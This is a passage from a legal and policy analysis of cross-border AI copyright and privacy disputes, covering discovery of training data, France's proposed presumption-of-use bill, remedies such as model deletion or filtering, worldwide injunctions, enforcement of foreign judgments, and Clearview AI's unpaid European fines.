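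The EU can reply that Article 53 applies equally to Mistral. Trade law also tolerates some rules about how foreigners make a product. In the 1990s the United States barred shrimp from countries whose fleets did not protect sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges first ruled against how the United States applied the ban, because it treated countries unequally, but accepted a revised version in 2001. That dispute concerned goods, and a chatbot is closer to a service, but the same emphasis on equal treatment would help the EU.

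Another objection is that developers will withhold their products, as several have already done in Europe for other reasons. This risk depends on what the rule requires. A summary of datasets costs very little compared with losing the European market. Obeying robots.txt is a greater burden, because the developer loses data that its competitors may have. Paying for every work could make a small market not worth serving.

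In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) argues on economic grounds that countries which strictly limit training data lose the chance to develop models that understand their own language and culture. He regards the EU's opt-out as a reasonable compromise, provided that opt-outs are standardised and machine-readable, and points out that copyright still protects creators against infringing output. That is true, but a newspaper that loses readers to a chatbot has no copyright claim over the output if the chatbot never repeats the newspaper's sentences.

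The most difficult objection is that one country ends up making law for others. Japan lets developers train on published works without offering an opt-out. Suppose a Tokyo company trains on Japanese novels posted on Japanese websites, some with a machine-readable opt-out, and then sells its model in France. Japanese authors also hold copyright in Europe, so on the full-reach reading the company would have to respect those opt-outs. The EU would give Japanese authors a power over a Japanese company's training in Japan that the Japanese legislature chose not to give them. Peukert's position avoids this result, because the developer took nothing from Europe.

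Defenders of the rule can answer that Japan's law remains intact, since the company may train as it likes and sell everywhere else. No country forbids a developer to honour opt-outs, so it can obey both legal systems. Applying only the law of the place of training would also let one country legislate for others. If a chatbot's model were trained in the United States, American judges would decide whether it could use a French novelist's work, even when French people use the chatbot.

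That answer works well for a single modest rule, but less well as more countries adopt their own. A developer can satisfy ten different opt-out rules by following the strictest, but payments for training add up. If India and four other countries each claimed 3 percent of a model's global revenue, the developer would owe 15 percent and might pay the same authors several times for the same copying. Countries could avoid this by taking a share only of what the developer earns from their own users.

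## Proof, remedies and enforcement across borders

A claimant that has found a court and an applicable law must still prove that the developer used its work and where it did so, as Getty Images learned in London. If the claimant wins, it also needs an order the developer can carry out and a way to make the developer comply or pay.

### What a claimant can learn about training data

In the United States, a claimant can collect most of the evidence after suing. The complaint only has to state facts that make the claim plausible. If it survives a motion to dismiss, each side can demand relevant documents, within reason, and question the other's staff under oath. The writers suing Meta in *Kadrey* obtained internal messages this way, including one from an engineer saying that torrenting from a corporate laptop didn't feel right.

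A training dataset is too large to hand over the way paper documents are, so in the *New York Times* suit OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its data on machines it controlled. In November 2024, after the lawyers and experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the results on one machine. The engineers recovered most of the files but not the original folder names, so the newspapers had to redo much of the work. A judge later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the newspapers could look for their articles in the answers.

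This evidence mostly stays in the case where a claimant obtained it. American judges usually limit who may see a developer's secrets and for what purpose, so a lawyer who has searched a dataset in New York cannot tell a publisher in Paris what was in it.

Foreign claimants can still seek evidence through American courts under section 1782 of title 28 of the US Code, which lets a federal court order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign case. If the publisher in the running example sued in Munich, it could ask a court in California to order the developer to produce its crawling records. The judge may refuse, and in *Intel v AMD* (2004) the Supreme Court told judges to consider whether the foreign court would welcome the evidence, how burdensome the request is, and whether the applicant is trying to get around the foreign court's limits. It also counts against an applicant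 if the company is a party to the foreign case, because the foreign court can then order it to produce the documents.

European courts expect a claimant to start with much more evidence. Under Article 6 of the EU's 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, a judge can order a developer to produce evidence if the claimant has already presented reasonably available evidence for its claim and has specified what it wants to see. An author who does not know whether their book is in a dataset will struggle to do either. French law also lets a copyright owner obtain an order, without warning the other side, for a bailiff to enter premises and copy evidence, but this does not work against a data centre in Texas. English courts order more disclosure than French or German ones, though normally only on issues the parties have already raised.

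European authors rely mostly on a model's output as evidence, as GEMA did in Munich. A publisher whose articles influenced a model without being memorised has no evidence comparable to the lyrics GEMA used. In *Like Company*, Advocate General Szpunar saw no evidence of training at all.

### The French proposal to presume use

In April 2026, the French Senate unanimously passed a bill, sponsored by Senator Laure Darcos, that would shift this burden. Under the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (2026), a court in a civil case would presume that an AI provider had used a protected work if some indication made that use plausible. The indication could come from how the provider developed or deployed the system, or from the system's output. The provider could then prove that it had not used the work. The rule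 would also apply to pending cases, which could include the suit that French authors and publishers brought against Meta in Paris in 2025.

Maurel (2026), the deputy who reported on the bill to the National Assembly, explains the presumption most fully in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles*. He presents it as second best to full disclosure of training data, which only the EU could require. The AI Act's training summary is too general to provide that disclosure. He says the indications that trigger the presumption should include proof that a developer used pirate libraries or that its model had memorised a text. He would also accept a resemblance in style, citing the pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli that spread across social media in March 2025.

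Style is the weakest of these examples. A model that draws convincingly in the studio's style has almost certainly trained on pictures that look like its films, but some of those could be fans' drawings, and the resemblance does not identify any particular frame. *Amendement N°AC15* (Thevenot, 2026) would have required several serious and consistent indications instead of one, but the committee kept the Senate's wording. It also rejected *Amendement N° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), which would have exempted providers that meet the AI Act's transparency duties. That exemption would have removed most of the presumption's value, since a provider can meet those duties without telling an author anything about a particular book.

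AI companies objected that they could not prove they had not used one particular item among billions. Maurel answers that developers choose their data and should be able to trace it. For text, the objection seems overstated, because a developer that has kept its dataset can search it for a sentence, as the newspapers' experts did in New York. The objection is stronger when a developer has deleted the data or adapted a model that someone else trained. OpenAI could easily rebut a claim like ANI's by showing that it had finished collecting training data before the articles appeared, although the presumption might still apply to articles that a chatbot found by searching the web.

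In March 2026, the Conseil d'État, which advises the French state on legislation, found that the bill did not conflict with EU law or the constitution. It reasoned that member states set their own rules of evidence and that the bill presumes use but not infringement. A developer could still rely on the text and data mining exception, for instance if the owner never opted out.

The presumption also does not establish where the developer used the work. Under Article 22 of Rome II, presumptions come from the law that governs the claim, so a French court would apply this one to claims under French copyright. If the court presumed that Meta had trained on a novel, and Meta showed that all the training took place in Texas, the French copyright claim would still fail. If the author relied on American copyright, the French presumption would probably not apply. The bill would help most with claims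 over copying or model answers in France, and in settlement talks, since a developer that cannot rebut the presumption has more reason to buy a licence.

The bill is not yet law. The Assembly's culture committee voted for a compromise amendment on 18 November, and the far-right National Rally tabled a series of further amendments the next day, after President Macron's party had sought to slow the bill (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). The Assembly ran out of time before it could debate the bill (Journal du Net, 2026, *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée à l'Assemblée*). Technology companies had warned that some models might leave France, but they named none, according to Boero (2026) in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* The European Parliament asked for a similar presumption in a March 2026 resolution, but this does not bind the Commission to propose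 one.

### What an order does to a model that serves every country

Once a claimant has proved its case, money is the simplest remedy, because a payment for infringement in Germany doesn't affect users in Brazil. Orders about the model itself are harder to confine to one country.

| Order | What the developer does | Effect on users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the weights stored in this country | Erases those copies and serves users from abroad | Little or none |
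| Delete the model everywhere | Withdraws it and offers another | Everyone loses the model |
| Retrain without the claimant's works | Pays for a new training run | Everyone gets the new model, unless the developer keeps the old one for other countries |
| Filter the answers | Stops the chatbot from repeating the works | None, if the filter covers only local users |
| Stop serving this country | Blocks users by location | None |

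A developer cannot simply remove one publisher's articles from a trained model's weights, so researchers have developed "machine unlearning", which adjusts the weights to suppress particular material without full retraining. Others have often recovered the suppressed material, however. Retraining is more reliable, but it is expensive enough that a developer might prefer to leave a small market.

In the United States, a judge can order the destruction of infringing copies and of articles used to make them under section 503 of the Copyright Act, and the *New York Times* asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its work. The Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete algorithms built on improperly obtained data, beginning with small ones such as the face recognition in the photo app Ever. Courts may be more reluctant to order the destruction of a general-purpose model with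 hundreds of millions of users. In *eBay v MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that judges must weigh the public interest before granting an injunction, and Justice Bansal had similar concerns in Delhi. In the *Bartz* settlement, Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated book files but did not have to delete any model.

Filters and blocks are therefore the more likely orders, and Italy has shown how a block works. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked users in Italy but kept the service running elsewhere. It restored access four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. It also gave people across Europe, not only Italians, a way to object to the use of their data for training.

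### Orders that claim worldwide effect

Some courts have ordered internet companies to act worldwide. In *Google v Equustek* (2017), Equustek, a small technology company in British Columbia, had obtained orders against Datalink, a former distributor that was selling a copy of its product. Datalink left the province and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from google.ca but not from Google's sites for other countries. The Supreme Court of Canada, by seven votes to two, upheld an order to remove Datalink's websites from search results worldwide. Most of Datalink's sales were outside Canada, so an order limited to Canada would have achieved little. The majority added that Google could ask the Canadian courts to change the order if obeying it would break another country's law.

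At Google's request, a federal court in California blocked enforcement of the order in the United States in November 2017. The judge relied on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects search engines from liability for other people's content. Google then asked the court in British Columbia to lift the order. That court refused in 2018 because the American ruling had not made it illegal for Google to obey. Google could therefore comply with the law of both countries by removing the pages.

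The Court of Justice of the European Union gave national judges more discretion in two cases in 2019. In *Google v CNIL*, the French data protection authority had fined Google €100,000 for removing links about individuals from its European sites only. The Court held that EU law requires Google to remove such links across the Union and at least seriously discourage users there from finding them on its other sites. EU law does not require worldwide removal, but national authorities may order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information.

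In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, an Austrian politician wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a "corrupt oaf", and similar posts. The Court of Justice held that the EU directive on online services does not stop a national court from ordering removal worldwide, within the limits of international law, but it did not define those limits.

Search links and posts are easier to deal with than models because a company can remove one and leave the rest. A claimant could fairly ask for a worldwide filter on a defamatory answer, but a copyright owner who wants a model deleted everywhere has to explain how one country's copyright can justify that. A German judge can stop a developer from copying lyrics in Germany, but extending the order to servers in Texas would prohibit copying that American law may allow. The judge would need to find infringement under American law too, and a worldwide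 order would require the same finding under the law of every country where the developer stores the weights.

#### Deletion in Delhi, preservation in New York

A developer can also face orders that conflict directly. When ANI wanted OpenAI to delete its articles, OpenAI told the Delhi High Court that an order to remove training data would be inconsistent with its legal duties in the United States, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI tells India court ChatGPT data removal will breach US legal obligations* (2025). Parties to American lawsuits must keep relevant evidence, and the *New York Times* was already suing over the data. Legal60's *OpenAI Tells Delhi High Court* quotes the company as saying it had to "preserve, and not delete the said training data".

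The conflict was real, because American courts can impose heavy penalties for destroying evidence. But it does not protect a developer for long. The duty to preserve ends when the American cases do, and it requires OpenAI only to keep the data, not to train on it. An Indian judge could order the company to store the articles separately, use them only as evidence and delete them once the American courts allow it. Bansal refused ANI an interim injunction for other reasons, so he did not need to draft such an order.

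American preservation duties can conflict with privacy law. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to erase or that privacy laws might require it to erase. OpenAI objected, and the duty to keep new conversations ended that September. European data protection law gives people a right to have their data erased, except when the data is needed for legal claims. Lawyers can disagree about whether that exception covers a claim brought in a foreign court by someone the user has never met.

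### Taking a judgment to another country

If the losing developer has money in the country where the claimant won, officials there can seize it. Otherwise the claimant has to ask the courts of a country where the developer has money to enforce the judgment. Within the EU, the Brussels I *bis* Regulation makes enforcement nearly automatic. A judgment from Munich takes effect in Ireland without any special procedure, so a German publisher can collect from a developer's Irish subsidiary if that company is the defendant. English copyright judgments have not had the same treatment since Brexit.

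The United States has no treaty in force for enforcing ordinary foreign judgments. Enforcement is mostly a matter of state law, and many states have adopted similar statutes. A California court will generally enforce a final foreign judgment for a sum of money. It must refuse if the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant, which could prevent enforcement of a European judgment that rested only on a website being accessible. It may refuse if the judgment offends American public policy. California's statute does not cover fines, taxes or injunctions, which is why the daily penalties in *LICRA v Yahoo!* were so difficult to enforce in the United States.

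A US court can consider fair use when deciding whether to enforce a foreign copyright judgment. Alan Wofsy, an art publisher in San Francisco, reproduced photographs of Picasso's works without permission, and a Paris court ordered him to pay €2 million. Wofsy argued in California that enforcing the judgment would offend public policy because French law has no fair use defence. In *de Fontbrune v Wofsy* (2022), the Ninth Circuit applied the four fair use factors, found that the copying would not have been fair use and rejected his argument. An AI developer with a strong fair use defence could raise the same objection with better prospects, so a publisher that wins in Munich might still have to argue about fair use in California.

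The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 was meant to make foreign judgments easier to enforce. It has been in force since September 2023, and it binds the EU, the UK and a small number of other countries. The United States has signed but not ratified it. Article 2 excludes privacy, defamation and intellectual property, the last because the negotiating countries could not agree how a treaty on judgments should treat rights that stop at national borders. The convention also does not cover administrative matters, so a regulator cannot use it to collect a fine.

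Claims over physical injury are only partly covered. One route to enforcement requires that the act that directly caused the harm happened in the country that gave the judgment. If an American company's faulty software injured a patient in Germany, the company could argue that it made its mistakes in America. The patient would do better to rely on another connection, such as a German branch whose activities led to the claim.

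### Clearview AI

Clearview AI's worldwide scraping has tested national law for longer than any chatbot developer's has. The American company collects pictures of faces from public websites, converts each face into numbers that describe its features and sells access to the database. A police officer uploads a photograph and receives similar faces with related information. The database holds tens of billions of images, according to the official summary of the Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025). After Clearview became widely known in January 2020, regulators on three continents began to investigate.

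| Place | What regulators ordered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec ordered it in 2021 to stop collecting residents' images and delete those it had | Clearview had left the market in 2020, and challenged the orders in court |
| Australia | Stop collecting and destroy Australians' images (2021) | Clearview dropped its appeal in 2023, and the regulator ended its pursuit in 2024 |
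| Italy and Greece | Fines of €20 million each (2022) | Unpaid |
| France | €20 million (2022), and €5.2 million more for not complying (2023) | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024) | Unpaid |
| UK | £7.5 million, and deletion of UK residents' data (2022) | Clearview appealed |

Clearview AI's European fines come to about €100 million by PPC Land's count. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reported that Clearview had paid none of them and had contested only the British decision.

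#### The British appeal

The British case depended on how far data protection law reaches. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart apply to a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the EU or the UK respectively. In 2023 a first-instance tribunal accepted that Clearview's work met this test, but held that the law did not apply because the company was serving foreign police and security agencies.

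The Upper Tribunal reversed that result on 6 October 2025. It held that the exclusion for activities outside EU law covers powers that states have kept for themselves, and does not extend to a private company just because its customers are foreign governments. It also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting, sorting and storing people's data with a view to later profiling, even if no human watches anyone. It held that the law also covers a company whose work relates to monitoring by its customers. The tribunal sent the case back to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified.

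Clearview obtained permission to appeal in December 2025, according to *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026) reports that Clearview disputes both readings of the monitoring rule and still argues that its services to foreign states are exempt. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO, told the court that the exemption argument fails if Clearview itself monitors people.

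The ruling has limited importance for chatbot developers such as OpenAI and Google, because the GDPR already covers foreign companies that offer a service to people in Europe, whether or not they monitor anyone. The monitoring rule is needed for companies with no local customers, such as Clearview, which told Meyer (2021) that it had never had a contract with an EU customer. A developer that only scrapes text for training would have a better argument than Clearview that the rule does not apply, because it does not set out to build profiles of individuals.

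Data protection law reaches further than copyright law because legislators wrote a rule for foreign companies into it, but that has not made fines easier to collect. American courts do not enforce other countries' fines, and Clearview has no European establishment with assets to seize. On 28 October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Managers who travel to Austria have more reason to worry about prosecution than about the company's unpaid fines. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the complaint as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have struggled.

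#### Deleting some of the faces

The deletion orders raise the same difficulty as orders about model weights, but less severely. A database of pictures has separate entries, so Clearview can delete one face without rebuilding the database. But Clearview often cannot tell from a picture where the person lives. In October 2026 it argued that a British deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It had also told a court in British Columbia that it could not pick out the province's residents. The judge upheld the British Columbia order anyway in December 2024, noting the steps Clearview had taken to exclude people in Illinois.

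Illinois could influence Clearview because the company is American. In 2022 Clearview settled a suit in an Illinois court by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private businesses across the United States. Compensation has been harder to obtain, even in the United States. Clearview could not afford large damages in a separate class action, so the lawyers negotiated a share in the company's future value for the people in its database. In July 2026 a federal appeals court rejected the deal. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*, the judges thought someone representing the nationwide class should have agreed to such "meager" benefits before the trial judge approved them.

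### Which developers are within reach

Clearview could ignore Europe because it had little to lose there. Large chatbot developers such as Google, Meta and Microsoft have European subsidiaries, staff, data centres and billions of euros in sales, and they generally defend cases in European courts and appeal when they lose. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had no office in India, but that August it announced one in New Delhi. In a report by Chaturvedi, Kalra and Vengattil for Reuters, the lawyer Dharmendra Chatur called the company's objection to Indian jurisdiction "a pre-Internet era argument", since Google, X and Facebook all litigate across India through their foreign companies.

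Having customers in a country can give a developer as much reason to obey its courts as having assets there. A developer that wants to keep selling subscriptions in Germany has a reason to obey a German court even if it keeps no money there, because defying the court makes it easier to exclude from the German market. For the same reason, the AI Act's power to restrict a model may work better than its fines against a company based entirely abroad.

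When a developer ignores an order, a court or regulator can sometimes turn to companies the developer depends on. The *Equustek* order was directed at Google because Datalink had vanished. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what it did with Italians' data. Within days, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores, although the company claimed that European law did not apply to it. People could still reach the chatbot through its website. European and British courts can order internet providers to block infringing sites, and Apple, Google and cloud companies all have local offices where courts can send orders.

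Enforcing a claim through payment firms is harder in the United States. In *Perfect 10 v Visa* (2007), the Ninth Circuit held that card companies did not infringe copyright by processing payments for sites that sold stolen pictures. A claimant would normally need an order against the developer before trying to seize money that a payment firm held for the developer.

Collecting a judgment from a Chinese developer with no foreign subsidiary is difficult but not impossible. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but whether they would enforce a copyright judgment is much less certain. MiniMax, which Hollywood studios are suing in Los Angeles, sells its video service abroad, so it has foreign income to lose. A developer that gives its model away and earns nothing outside China would have little reason to appear in court.

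The people who supplied the data are often the hardest defendants to reach. In September 2024 a federal judge in New York ordered the operators of the pirate library LibGen to pay textbook publishers $30 million, but the publishers did not know who the operators were and had little prospect of collecting. A year later Anthropic, an identifiable company with billions of dollars from investors, agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from LibGen and a similar site.

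A court cannot recall a model's weights once they have been published. A court in California could order a local developer to take down an infringing model, and the developer would probably obey. But people who had already downloaded the model would still have their copies, including in countries where the court has no power. The claimant may also not know whom to sue.
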